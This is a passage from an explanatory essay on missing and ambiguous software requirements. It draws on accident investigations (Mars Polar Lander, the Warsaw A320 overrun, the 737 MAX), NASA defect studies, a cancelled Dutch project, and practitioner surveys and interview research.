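People on the project had most of the knowledge they needed to catch this. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal. Two weeks later, reviewers went through the touchdown code without the sensor engineer, who would probably have known about the signal. In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly because of an error in a drawing. They corrected the wiring and confirmed that pushing up on the footpads registered as a touchdown,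 but they did not unfold the legs again. In another test, the software correctly ignored a sensor that was stuck on, which gave the engineers some confidence.

Before the landing, a team of more than 50 experts listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure. According to JPL, they had no concerns after hearing the contractor's account of the design and testing. The fault was found by accident during a test of the 2001 lander. An engineer pressed the "touchdown" button too early, released it, and was surprised when the engines later shut down prematurely.

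The lander sent no data during its descent, so this explanation remains an inference, though a well-supported one. The board reports two trials in which engineers unfolded the legs of the 2001 lander in a cold vacuum chamber. Each time, at least one leg gave a false signal of 25 milliseconds or longer, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more produces two consecutive readings. The board saw "little doubt" about the probable cause.

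On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the main and backup guidance computers received the same unexpected value and both shut down, as their designers intended. The designers had assumed that any such error would come from a random hardware fault, which a backup computer could handle. Leveson examined the Ariane 5 loss and four others in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* and found that most components had operated according to their specifications.

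### Warsaw 1993: an aircraft that had landed, but not according to its sensors

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank. One of the pilots and a passenger died. The reverse-thrust example in Godfrey and colleagues' slides looks like a simplified version of this accident. In their example, pulses from the wheels determine whether the pilots can use reverse thrust. The official account, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), describes different logic.

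An A320 slows down with three devices, and each had its own condition:

- **Thrust reversers**, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards, worked only if the shock absorbers in both main landing gears were compressed. Each needed a load of at least 6,300 kilograms.
- **Ground spoilers**, panels that rise from the wings and reduce lift, needed either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots at both main gears.
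- **Wheel brakes** needed the wheels to be turning fast enough, but did not depend on the shock absorbers.

Such conditions exist because it can be disastrous if reversers or spoilers deploy fully in flight. For the reversers, the entailment condition D, S ⊢ R looks like this:

| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| R | Reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is on the runway | available ⇔ on runway |
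| S | The system makes reverse thrust available if and only if both shock absorbers are compressed | available ⇔ both compressed |
| D | Both shock absorbers are compressed if and only if the aircraft is on the runway | both compressed ⇔ on runway |

R follows from D and S, so the logic is valid. The error is in D, which consists of two claims. The first, that compressed shock absorbers mean the aircraft is on the runway, protects against reverse thrust in the air, and it held at Warsaw. The second, that an aircraft on the runway has compressed both shock absorbers, was false for nine seconds.

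| Seconds after first contact | Metres along the 2,800-metre runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | The right main gear touches down, at a ground speed of 170 knots |
| 4 | 1,113 | The pilots have selected full reverse thrust, without effect |
| 9 | 1,525 | The left shock absorber compresses, unlocking the spoilers and reversers |
| 11 | 1,680 | The spoilers reach their full angle |
| 14 | 1,900 | The engines reach full reverse thrust |
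| 31 | 2,800 | The aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

The delay began with the weather. Air traffic control had warned the pilots of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Ladkin explains in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, from RVS, his research group at Bielefeld University, that pilots often add speed in case windshear reduces their airspeed. If the expected loss doesn't come, the aircraft lands fast and its wings still carry part of its weight. This crew added about 20 knots. They also banked right to counter a crosswind, so one side touched down first.

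At that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight. Compressing both shock absorbers took a load of at least 12,600 kilograms, about a fifth of that weight, and the Main Commission found that lift did not fall far enough to allow this until the airspeed had dropped to 136 knots.

The wet runway mattered more for the wheels. For the spoilers, D also had to include the claim that an aircraft on the runway has either compressed both shock absorbers or spun up the wheels on both sides. A wheel rolling normally at 170 knots would easily exceed 72 knots. But the wheel-speed condition did not help, because the left wheels had little or no firm contact with the ground and the aircraft was probably aquaplaning from the start, with its tyres sliding on a film of water. The wheel brakes began to work only about four seconds after the left shock absorber compressed.

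R itself has a weakness, because "on the runway" is imprecise. The bump on the right made the pilots wrongly believe that both main gears were down. The designers had defined landing by a chosen load on the shock absorbers, and the pilots could not override this definition, even in an emergency.

Between the compression of the left shock absorber and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed by about 1.9 metres per second every second. If it had started braking at that rate on first contact, nine seconds earlier, it would have stopped just before the end. This rough calculation overstates the early braking, because brakes are less effective while the wings still produce lift. But it suggests that the logic mattered and that the fast, late touchdown left very little margin.

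The Main Commission attributed the accident to incorrect decisions and actions by the crew, who landed with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit although they could still have broken off the landing. It named the braking logic and gaps in the operations manual only as factors that also affected the crew's actions. The manual allowed pilots to add 20 knots for windshear but gave no method for calculating the extra runway this required. The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers. RVS's *The A320 Accident in Warsaw* describes a later analysis by Höhl and Ladkin, which identified causal factors that the official report mentions but does not list as causes.

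### Boeing 737 MAX: an assumption about pilots

Domain assumptions can be about people as well as machinery. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, so a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly adjusted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

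The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing's safety assessment had covered unintended stabiliser movement by MCAS. Boeing had rated the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". In doing so, Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the movement and act at once by pulling back on the controls, trimming the aircraft and, if necessary, following a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

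In the terms used for Warsaw, R is the requirement that unintended MCAS activation must not lead to a loss of control, and S specifies when MCAS moves the stabiliser. R follows from S only if D includes the assumption that pilots who experience an unwanted movement will recognise it and stop it in time.

Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would and observing how pilots coped. But it did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause the movement. In the real flights, that fault also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to identify the problem amid these alerts while MCAS kept moving the stabiliser after they had corrected it. The Safety Board concluded that the crews' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions. It recommended that manufacturers account for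 every alert a failure might trigger when they assume that pilots will respond correctly.

In this test, as in the one with the stuck sensor on Mars Polar Lander, engineers tried a simpler version of the failure that later occurred, and the good result made them more confident that the system could handle the real one.

### Hindsight, selection and the missing successes

Much of the evidence depends on how someone classified each incident, and reasonable people can disagree about the classification. Prokop's teams put the 737 MAX among the accidents that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, which is hard to reconcile with a safety assessment that discussed unintended MCAS activation. They gave the same label to the 2012 crash of a Tupolev Tu-204 in Moscow. That plane also ran off a runway after touching down too lightly to compress the landing gear on both sides. The Warsaw report had described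 much the same problem 18 years earlier, although the Tupolev's design was older than that report. Prokop calls this category highly subjective and potentially controversial.

Counts of causes have a similar problem, because one accident can be accurately classified in more than one way. Warsaw would count as crew error in a sort by official cause, but requirements engineers use it as an example of a false domain assumption. HSE's method allows only one primary cause per incident, so a different analyst might have produced quite different shares from the same 34 files.

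Hindsight makes omissions look more obvious than they were. After a lander crashes, one line of code or one lost sentence stands out, but before the crash it was one of many details that somebody might have questioned. The test for missing code is especially easy to meet in hindsight, because for many failures one can imagine some extra code that would have helped. Prokop says it is far easier to know what to add after a mishap than to predict the failure.

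The collections also depend on which failures people investigated and wrote about. More than half of Prokop's 55 incidents involve spacecraft, which are expensive, rare and well documented. The Warsaw accident is not included, though it seems to fit her criteria. Even a thorough investigation may not examine the requirements. Leveson found that several official reports blamed the software without looking in any depth at how people had developed it.

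The biggest gap is that neither collection includes projects that went well. If 44 per cent of all control systems had inadequate specifications, including those that never cause an incident, HSE's figure would give no reason to think that a poor specification raises the risk. If only 5 per cent of trouble-free systems had one, the same figure would mean that a poor specification multiplies the odds of an incident by about 15. HSE's data fit either case. Defect records from whole projects, such as those Lutz studied for spacecraft software, fill part of this gap because they include errors that engineers caught before anything went wrong.

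## What defect records from software projects show about missing and ambiguous requirements

Engineers building a large system usually file a report whenever a test fails or the system does something unexpected. The report describes the problem, and someone later adds the cause and the fix. Researchers have used these reports to find out how many of the problems began with the requirements. Unlike accident reports, these reports include problems that engineers caught in time, but they still leave out problems that nobody noticed.

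### Voyager and Galileo: tracing errors back to their source

In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) studied 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of two space projects, Voyager and Galileo. An error counted as safety-related if its effects could have been significant or catastrophic. Voyager had 87 safety-related errors and Galileo had 122, together 54 per cent of the total.

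For each error, Lutz asked "why" three times:

1. What was wrong with the program?
2. What human error led to that fault? Somebody might have misunderstood the specification of an interface, for example.
3. What flaw in the process made the human error likely? One example is poor communication between systems engineers and software developers.

In the later Mars Polar Lander case, the program fault was the missing line of code, the human error was that the programmers did not know about the safeguard, and one process flaw was the loss of a sentence from the requirements.

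At the first step, about half of the safety-related faults were in functions that existed but did not do what the requirements said (52 per cent on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo). The rest were omitted operations (often a check that incoming data made sense), wrong values for a condition or limit, and faulty interactions with other components. Wrong values were especially dangerous, since 73 per cent of them were safety-related.

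The second step traced these apparently ordinary programming mistakes, apart from the interface faults, mainly to people failing to recognise or understand a requirement. The interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between the development team and other groups, often the systems engineers. Misunderstandings within a team played a much smaller part.

At the third step, the most common flaw behind the functional faults was that nobody had identified the requirement. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising requirements, which are a subset of the 209 safety-related errors. Imprecise or unsystematic specifications were more than twice as likely to accompany safety-related functional faults as other functional faults.

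The interface faults, by contrast, often arose because nobody had documented how the hardware behaved, and the developers worked from incomplete information and wrong assumptions. Such errors are false domain assumptions. A hardware engineer might have revealed them if asked, which stakeholders would not have done by saying what they wanted.

Lutz concluded that safety-related errors tend to start in the requirements, while other errors more often start in design. Similarly, NASA engineers who later reviewed spacecraft software found that most of the 130 root causes they identified came from a poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, not from coding (NASA, 2013).

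The timing of the tests may exaggerate this pattern. Unit tests, which programmers run before the whole system is assembled, catch many coding errors but not missing requirements. Requirements errors would therefore make up a larger share of the errors left for system testing than of all errors.

Lutz's recommendations included writing formal specifications alongside the ordinary-language ones, which should help with imprecision. It can also expose some omissions, because certain formal methods require a response to every possible input, though only among the inputs somebody has thought to include. Lutz also recommended explicit requirements for "defensive design", such as checking inputs and handling unexpected conditions.

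### Requirements discovered during testing and flight

Ten years later, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* (2003), Lutz and Mikulski of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory looked at how people discover requirements after a system has been built. They used 326 reports from testing the twin Mars Exploration Rovers and 189 reports from seven spacecraft in flight, the latter covering only the most critical problems.

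Testers and operators filed these reports whenever the software surprised them, even if it later turned out to be working correctly. The reports therefore also include cases where a requirement was right and someone had misunderstood it. The researchers each classified every report separately, then resolved their disagreements by discussion.

They found that 65 of the test reports (20 per cent) and 25 of the flight reports (13 per cent) involved discovering or misunderstanding a requirement. They sorted these reports into four mechanisms according to what people had learned and how they responded.

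| What people discovered | How they responded | Testing | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing or incomplete requirement | Changed the software | 35 | 11 |
| An unexpected interaction between requirements | Changed an operating procedure | 3 | 7 |
| Their own confusion about a requirement | Improved the documentation | 5 | 3 |
| Their own confusion about a requirement | Changed nothing | 22 | 4 |
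| **Total** | | **65** | **25** |

In one case of a missing requirement, a cloud of debris temporarily blinded a spacecraft, which then had difficulty determining its position. Engineers added requirements so that the software could cope if this happened again. During testing, missing requirements more often concerned timing. For instance, it turned out that one component had to wait for a motor to finish its first move.

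Nobody had realised that a spacecraft should send only one stream of data at a time until it sent two at once and an unexpected interaction came to light. The team enforced this rule through an operating procedure, which was cheaper and less risky than changing the flight software. But a procedure works only if operators follow it every time, and on a long mission the people who know the reason for it may leave.

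In one case, a command caused a drop in battery power. The software had behaved as required, but the operators had misunderstood what the command would do, so the team added an explanation to the flight rules. Another case of confusion arose because "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover and "stow" meant opening it. The project left this unchanged, although the report warned that the same misunderstanding could arise on future spacecraft.

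Classifying a report as confusion assumes that the recorded requirement was right. One tester sent commands to a component that was switched off and expected it to reject them, but it carried them out when it restarted. The requirements called for this behaviour, yet Lutz and Mikulski describe the tester's expectation as reasonable. If most of the people entitled to judge the system would have shared that expectation, the requirement was wrong.

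Requirements were missing or interacted unexpectedly in 38 test reports and 18 flight reports. People were confused about requirements in 27 test reports and 7 flight reports. The first kind of problem outnumbered the second by a larger ratio in flight than in testing, but this may be because the flight reports covered only critical problems.

Lutz and Mikulski's companion paper, *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, examined the 44 critical in-flight problems that called for changes to flight software. Fifteen needed only a change to the code, and nine needed a change to the design logic. Eleven led to new requirements, none of which corrected an earlier requirement that had been wrong. Lutz and Mikulski take this as a sign that testing is effective at removing faulty requirements.

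Seven of the eleven new requirements dealt with rare events. In one case, both units of a redundant pair failed, a queue of messages overflowed and the computer restarted. The other four compensated for hardware problems. Some of these may not have been omissions. When a damaged solar panel could not unfold as planned, the software had to adapt to a change in the world. The fault was more like a false domain assumption when an antenna caused noise in nearby sensors, because the design presumably relied on readings without that noise.

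Lutz and Mikulski found it hard to see how better requirements work during development could have prevented these eleven changes, because the missing requirements involved subtle, rare or unexpected circumstances. They still recommend more thorough analysis of hazards and possible failures. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) argues that people keep discovering requirements for many complex systems after deployment. If so, a formal specification completed before launch will lack some of what stakeholders turn out to need, however careful the interviews with them were.

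These figures come from one laboratory's spacecraft, which undergo unusually extensive testing, and all the test reports come from a single project. An ordinary company might release software with many of the faulty requirements that these engineers removed before launch.

### A failed project with highly ambiguous requirements

Unlike these studies, *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (De Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010) set out to measure the effect of ambiguity, in a data-processing system whose requirements were written in Dutch. The contractor spent more than 40,000 hours on the project, about four times the original estimate. An independent test team then found over 100 problems serious enough to block acceptance, and the project was cancelled in May 2009. The contractor blamed many of the problems on ambiguous requirements.

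De Bruijn and Dekkers first tested whether the requirements really were ambiguous, using a sample of 102 out of 279:

- **Independent readers.** Three professionals who did not know the project wrote down how they understood each requirement, then compared notes. They agreed on 36 requirements, had two readings of 41, and had three different readings of 25.
- **A checklist.** Two software engineers looked for known types of linguistic ambiguity and found at least one in 82 requirements. Vagueness was the most common, affecting 58.
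- **A parser.** Alpino, a program that analyses Dutch grammar, found more than one possible structure for 94 requirements. Many of these differences would never confuse a human reader.

At least one of the two human tests found ambiguity in 91 per cent of the sample, so the contractor was right about the document.

To find out what had caused the problems, De Bruijn and Dekkers analysed 40 of the 109 blocking or urgent issues that concerned the system itself. They picked five that looked likely to have come from ambiguity and chose the other 35 at random. They blamed ambiguity only if the program satisfied one valid reading of the requirement, the testers rejected it because of another valid reading, and clearer wording would have prevented the dispute. They excluded cases where the requirement deliberately left a design choice open and the testers simply preferred a different design.

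| Cause | Issues |
|---|---|
| Incorrect implementation | 27 |
| Missing requirement | 5 |
| Feature present, but the testers did not find it | 3 |
| Problem could not be reproduced | 3 |
| Ambiguous requirement | 1 |
| Request for a new feature | 1 |
| **Total** | **40** |

The only case of ambiguity was a requirement that batch programs finish "within a reasonable time frame". The contractor spent about 550 hours, roughly 2 per cent of the 30,000-hour overrun, making them faster and still did not know what speed would be acceptable.

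Some of the classifications are debatable. In one case, the testers complained that they could not control the application from the keyboard. The requirement asked for keyboard control, and the contractor had provided it, though without some of the key combinations the testers expected. De Bruijn and Dekkers counted this as a feature the testers had not found, but another analyst might have blamed the vague requirement. Even if ambiguity had caused all five suspicious issues, it would still have been a minor cause, because De Bruijn and Dekkers had read all 109 issues before picking out those five.

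The figure of 27 incorrect implementations needs more caution, because an issue was counted if the contractor agreed that the program's behaviour was undesirable, even if the program violated no requirement. When de Bruijn and Dekkers rechecked 13 of these issues, they found no hidden ambiguity, but nine had no requirement behind them. For those nine, the testers had suggested improvements, and the contractor had accepted them as bugs without much discussion.

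If the 14 issues that they did not recheck were similar, about 19 of the 27 would not correspond to any requirement. Adding the five missing requirements and the new feature request would bring the total to 25 of the 40 issues, so most of the issues would concern something that nobody had written down. De Bruijn and Dekkers would classify the nine issues as requests for new features, because the contractor had been free to choose the design. But in some of these cases, which only the customer could identify, the testers may have been pointing out a real need that the requirements never stated.

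### Why the ambiguity did so little damage

The contractor knew from the start that the requirements were unclear. It held workshops with the customer, budgeted at 180 hours, and produced an elaborate design. The customer never formally agreed to this design, and the test team worked from the original requirements, but the developers and testers mostly understood those requirements in compatible ways. The result of 1 in 40 therefore measures the harm that remained after a lot of effort to clarify the requirements.

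Working out what the requirements meant also took time. Project records do not show how much of the 30,000-hour overrun it accounted for, so ambiguity may have harmed the budget more than the program.

De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that an obviously poor document prompts people to ask questions. A document that looks good might cause more trouble, because developers would trust it and choose one reading without noticing that another was possible. This is speculation, but it fits the water-tank example.

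The three independent readers give a rough idea of what could happen if nobody asked. For the 41 requirements with two readings, two of the readers agreed and the third did not, so a randomly chosen pair would disagree two times out of three. For the 25 requirements with three readings, any pair would disagree. Over the whole sample, the expected share of disagreements is

(41 × 2/3 + 25) / 102 ≈ 51%

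If a customer and a programmer interpreted requirements as differently as two of these readers did, a programmer who asked no questions would misunderstand about half of them. That estimate is probably too high, because the readers knew nothing about the project and some of their differences were trivial, but it is still far above the 1 in 40 observed after the workshops. A person or program that translates requirements into formulas without asking anyone is in much the same position as those readers.

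The three readers also agreed on the meaning of some ambiguous requirements. One was for an overview of old and new values "with difference percentages". When de Bruijn and Dekkers tried to write it as a formula, they saw that the difference could be divided by either the old value or the new one. If a value rises from 80 to 100, the difference is 25 per cent of the old value but 20 per cent of the new one.

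Ribeiro (2016), in *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*, looked for ambiguities that readers tend to resolve without noticing. Three real specifications contained an average of one every 15 pages, ranging from one every 3 pages to one every 56. The chief requirements engineer of each project reviewed the ambiguities that seemed likely to do the most damage. None of these had caused expensive damage, apparently because all the requirements engineers had read them the same way. Ribeiro concludes that not looking for such ambiguities would have been the cheapest option for these projects.

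Agreement among engineers is reassuring only if the customer interprets the requirement the same way. The engineers in the water-tank example also agreed with each other, but their interpretation was dangerous. A chief requirements engineer is well placed to know whether a misunderstanding caused expensive rework, but may not know whether users have quietly put up with something they didn't want.

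Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues (2013) put their conclusion in the title of their empirical evaluation, *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected*. One of them, Daniel Berry, had good reason to expect the opposite. He had helped write the handbook behind the checklist that de Bruijn and Dekkers used, and he had co-written an earlier paper with Kamsties and colleagues, which warned that unnoticed disagreements between customers and developers can lead to disastrous failures.

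In *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*, Ribeiro and Berry (2020) say that all the work on methods and tools for removing ambiguity assumes that removing it is necessary and worth the effort. They cite studies by de Bruijn and Dekkers and by Philippo and colleagues as two attempts to test this assumption. These studies cast doubt on it for the kinds of project they examined, but they are too few to settle the question for software in general.

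### Which loss does more harm

Missing requirements did more harm than ambiguous ones in most of these records. They were the most common flaw behind the functional faults in Lutz's safety-related errors, and they outnumbered ambiguous requirements by at least five to one in the cancelled project. The pattern may extend to commercial products. Lutz and Mikulski cite Lauesen and Vinter's study of 200 defect reports from the first few months after a product's release. About half of the reports involved requirements, and missing requirements were the most frequent cause.

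A plausible reason is that a careful reader can notice an ambiguous sentence and ask about it, whereas a missing requirement leaves no text to prompt a question. In a project where people talk to each other, ambiguities should therefore tend to be resolved sooner than omissions. Where nobody asks questions, ambiguities are not resolved this way, and none of these studies measured how much harm they then do.

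The categories of missing and ambiguous requirements also overlap. "Within a reasonable time frame" is ambiguous, but it could equally be counted as a missing requirement for a specific time limit. Confusion doesn't always come from ambiguous wording either, since an operator may misunderstand a clear requirement or never have read it. A researcher who drew these lines differently could get considerably different counts from the same records.

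Defect counts are also a poor measure of harm, because they give a minor annoyance the same weight as a fault that could destroy a spacecraft. Lutz's safety-related errors and the in-flight reports avoid most of this problem by including only serious cases, but those studies did not treat ambiguity as a separate cause. De Bruijn and Dekkers did, but they studied a single project. There is therefore no direct comparison of the harm that missing and ambiguous requirements cause in safety-critical systems.

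Even if ambiguity does less harm, removing it may be worthwhile because it can take little time. De Bruijn and Dekkers rewrote five ambiguous requirements in about half a day, increasing their average length from 25 to 46 words. The independent readers then agreed on the meaning of four of them. The fifth was still ambiguous because of a vague word, and making it precise would have meant dictating a solution that the customer had not asked for. At this rate, rewriting the roughly 250 ambiguous requirements in the full document would have taken about 25 working days, or 200 hours, on a project that took 40,000 hours. This estimate excludes the time needed to check with the customer that each new version says what they intended.

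## What practitioners report, and what goes wrong in requirements interviews

A defect report can show that a requirement was missing or unclear, but it rarely explains why nobody asked about it in time. To find out why, researchers have questioned people who work on software projects and recorded interviews in which analysts try to find out what a customer wants.

### A survey of 228 organisations

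In 2012, Daniel Méndez Fernández and Stefan Wagner started a series of international surveys because they felt research on requirements relied too much on conventional wisdom. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) reports on the round held in 2014 and 2015. They invited one representative from each organisation, or from each business unit of a large one, and collected the answers anonymously. Of the 354 organisations in ten countries that agreed to take part, 228 completed the questionnaire.

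The respondents saw a list of 21 problems drawn from earlier studies. They ranked the five that were most critical in their own projects, described the causes and effects in their own words, and marked any that they considered a major cause of project failure. They chose these ten most often:

| Problem | Organisations naming it | Of these, blamed it for project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 (39%) |
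| Communication flaws between team and customer | 93 (41%) | 45 (48%) |
| Moving targets (changing goals, processes or requirements) | 76 (33%) | 39 (51%) |
| Underspecified requirements that are too abstract | 76 (33%) | 28 (37%) |
| Not enough time | 72 (32%) | 24 (33%) |
| Communication flaws within the team | 62 (27%) | 25 (40%) |
| Stakeholders who confuse requirements with known solutions | 56 (25%) | 10 (18%) |
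| Insufficient support by the customer | 45 (20%) | 24 (53%) |
| Inconsistent requirements | 44 (19%) | 15 (34%) |
| Weak access to customer needs or business information | 42 (18%) | 16 (38%) |

Incomplete or hidden requirements were the most common complaint, but respondents who named them blamed them for project failure less often (43 of 109) than those who named communication flaws with the customer (45 of 93). With samples of this size, the nine-point difference could easily be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval about −5 to +23 points, treating the two groups as independent). A later overview, *Supporting Requirements Engineering Research that Industry Needs* (Méndez Fernández, 2017), ranks moving targets first by failure ratio, though insufficient customer support has a slightly higher ratio in the published figures. The order near the top means little. The only problem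 that stands out clearly is stakeholders asking for a particular solution, because few respondents blamed it for a failed project.

The full wording of the fourth problem mentions requirements that "allow for various interpretations", so it largely corresponds to ambiguity. Missing requirements therefore lead ambiguous ones by 109 to 76, a much smaller margin than in the defect records. One possible reason is that practitioners also remember ambiguities that took some effort to clear up but never became defects.

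### What the respondents blamed

The researchers sorted the respondents' explanations into 92 kinds of cause. The most common were lack of time and lack of experience, each named by 18 per cent of the organisations, followed by weak qualifications at 14 per cent. For incomplete or hidden requirements, no single cause made up more than about 9 per cent of the answers. Poor elicitation techniques and a lack of completeness checks accounted for about 4 per cent each. Changing any one habit does not seem enough to stop a company from losing requirements.

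According to the comments on communication, developers in some large companies never meet the users, because sales teams and product managers "act as proxies for the end user". Small companies complained of customers who skip meetings or have no time to explain what they need. Twenty organisations blamed customers who do not know what they want. The survey went to the organisations that build the software, not to their customers, who might have described the same projects differently.

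Incomplete or hidden requirements were among the top three problems for every combination of company size and development method that Méndez Fernández and colleagues examined. Eighteen of the 30 small agile companies named them, even though agile teams deliver software in short steps and ask for feedback after each one, which ought to reduce the problem. Fourteen of the 30 large companies that plan their projects in advance also named them.

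The rankings depend partly on who answered. In the first round, held mainly in Germany, communication with the customer ranked sixth instead of second. About a third of the answers in the second round came from Brazil. *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements* (Kalinowski, Felderer and colleagues, 2016) reports that 254 of the 334 Brazilian invitations went to companies that held a current assessment of their software processes, which may make them more careful than most. Few of the organisations surveyed build safety-critical systems, and Méndez Fernández and colleagues say they cannot tell how the results would differ for such systems.

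### Projects that use machine learning

A third round began in 2017 with 57 researchers covering 25 countries. Between January and April 2022, several of the same researchers surveyed people who build systems with machine-learning components, and received 188 complete responses. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports that project leaders and data scientists usually handle the requirements. Only 11 per cent of respondents said that requirements engineers did so in their organisation. Interviews were the most common way of finding out what stakeholders wanted, reported by 56 per cent. A few people wrote in answers such as "invented" and "wishful thinking". About 17 per cent said that their projects did not document requirements.

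Two thirds of respondents chose managing customer expectations as one of the hardest tasks, and 57 per cent chose aligning requirements with the data. The data problem hardly arises in conventional software. It occurs, for example, when a customer wants a system to recognise something for which nobody has collected examples.

In *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024) asked the same respondents what had made projects fail. Among the 139 who gave a main reason, the most common was difficulty understanding the problem. The respondents had no list to choose from, so the result supports the earlier survey in a way that repeating its questionnaire could not.

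The confidence intervals in both papers are misleadingly narrow. The interval for interviews runs from 55.6 to 56.0 per cent, but with 171 answers the ordinary sampling error is about 7 points either way. The published range appears to show how precisely the researchers calculated the average of 1,000 computer-generated resamples, rather than the sampling error. Even a correct interval would not account for any bias from recruiting people through partner companies and social media.

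### Flawed requirements at a defence company

*Practitioners' perceptions on requirements smells* (Gentili and Falessi, 2025) provides some of the missing evidence on safety-critical work. Gentili is an engineer at MBDA Italy, part of a multinational defence company. A "smell" is a sign that a written requirement may be defective, for instance because it is ambiguous or no test could show whether the system meets it.

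Gentili and Falessi first interviewed ten experienced engineers, whom the head of the department helped select. Eight of them put ambiguity among the three most severe smells, and eight said the same of unverifiable requirements. The researchers then sent a survey to all 122 people in the company's software engineering function and received 58 usable responses. Each respondent divided 100 points among ten smells by severity and another 100 by frequency. Overall, they rated ambiguous and unverifiable requirements as the most severe, and ambiguous and incomplete ones as the most frequent.

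One engineer explained that an obvious ambiguity does little harm because the team can resolve it before anyone writes code, while the harmful ones go unnoticed until integration testing or even maintenance. Another gave the example of a requirement that a computation have high priority and run fast. Without a time limit, the requirement can't be clearly tested, so the system may pass whatever test somebody devises and then malfunction in use. But a technical expert said that an abstract requirement left room to choose a better architecture.

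At MBDA, ambiguity ranked above incompleteness on both scales, the reverse of the international survey. Safety-critical work may be different, but the definitions probably explain much of the reversal. In Gentili and Falessi's survey, an incomplete requirement is one that somebody wrote down without enough detail. The survey was therefore poorly suited to detecting the omissions that did the most harm in the defect records.

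The engineers' view of ambiguity also seems to conflict with findings from the cancelled Dutch project, where ambiguity caused very few of the serious problems. Gentili and Falessi warn that the effects engineers perceive may not be real. A function that is hard to describe is often also hard to build, and its developers may blame the description for problems that better wording would not have prevented.

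Opinion surveys are good evidence of which problems practitioners notice and worry about, but much weaker evidence of what caused a project to fail. Their percentages also depend on the question. In a 2018 survey by the Project Management Institute, cited in *Req-Space* (2026), 35 per cent of respondents chose inaccurate requirements gathering as one of up to three main causes of project failure. That figure is not comparable with the 48 per cent who named incomplete or hidden requirements, because the two surveys had different respondents, different options and different numbers of choices.

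Surveys can also miss problems that respondents are unaware of. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021), an interview study at 12 companies, identified tacit knowledge as a challenge and noted that none of the earlier studies it used for comparison had done so. Tacit knowledge was also missing from the 21 problems that Méndez Fernández and colleagues listed for their respondents, although the list included "hidden requirements", which comes close.

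### What customers leave unsaid

*Interview Review*, by Spoletini, Ferrari and colleagues, describes tacit knowledge as information that matters to the system but goes unstated, often because the customer is not aware of it or finds it too hard to describe. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) gives the more ordinary reason that experts leave out what they consider common sense.

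Suppose an analyst asks a hospital pharmacist how to approve a prescription. The pharmacist lists the official checks but does not mention phoning the ward when a dose looks odd for the patient's age, because any pharmacist would do that. An analyst from outside the profession has no reason to ask about it. Even if the subject comes up, the pharmacist may not be able to explain what makes a dose look odd. The analyst could learn about the phone call by asking a good question, but might learn how the pharmacist judges doses only by watching the pharmacist work or trying out a prototype. This is why analysts usually combine interviews with other techniques.

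Analysts also make mistakes. They may favour information that fits what they already know, and so record their own assumptions instead of users' needs, according to *LLMREI* (2025), a study of interviews conducted by language models. Confidence makes this worse. One respondent to the international survey complained of a team that "believes to be very qualified to understand the business". An analyst may also accept a solution without asking what problem it is meant to solve. If a customer asks for an export button, the analyst may write that down and never learn that the customer wanted a monthly report.

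Sticking to a prepared list of questions can also be a mistake, because it leaves little room to pursue an unexpected answer. But improvising is not necessarily better, since a systematic review by Davis and colleagues found structured interviews to be among the most effective ways of gathering information. An interviewer has to listen, take notes and think of the next question at the same time, and can easily let an unclear remark pass. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) lists cognitive limitations among the obstacles to a good interview.

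### Ambiguity in conversation

Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi classify these unclear moments by what happens in the analyst's mind. They define ambiguity more broadly than is usual for written requirements, including remarks that make sense but seem incomplete or contradict something the analyst believed. The examples below come from an invented interview about a gym's booking app.

| Kind | What the analyst experiences | Example |
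|---|---|---|
| Interpretation unclarity | Cannot understand the remark | The customer uses a slang term for a type of class |
| Acceptance unclarity | Understands the remark, but it seems incomplete or inconsistent | "Members can cancel at any time", after an earlier mention of a cancellation deadline |
| Multiple understanding | Sees two or more sensible meanings | "This week's classes" could mean the next seven days or Monday to Sunday |
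| Detected incorrect disambiguation | Had a doubt, settled on a meaning, and later learns that it was wrong | Wonders who the "regulars" are, guesses weekly visitors, then hears that they are people who pay monthly |
| Undetected incorrect disambiguation | Had no doubt, and later learns that the meaning was wrong | Takes "members" to mean paying customers, then hears that staff are included |

In the first three cases, the analyst notices the difficulty at once and can ask about it. The answer may reveal something the customer would never have thought to mention. Someone reading a written requirement can ask only by going back to its author.

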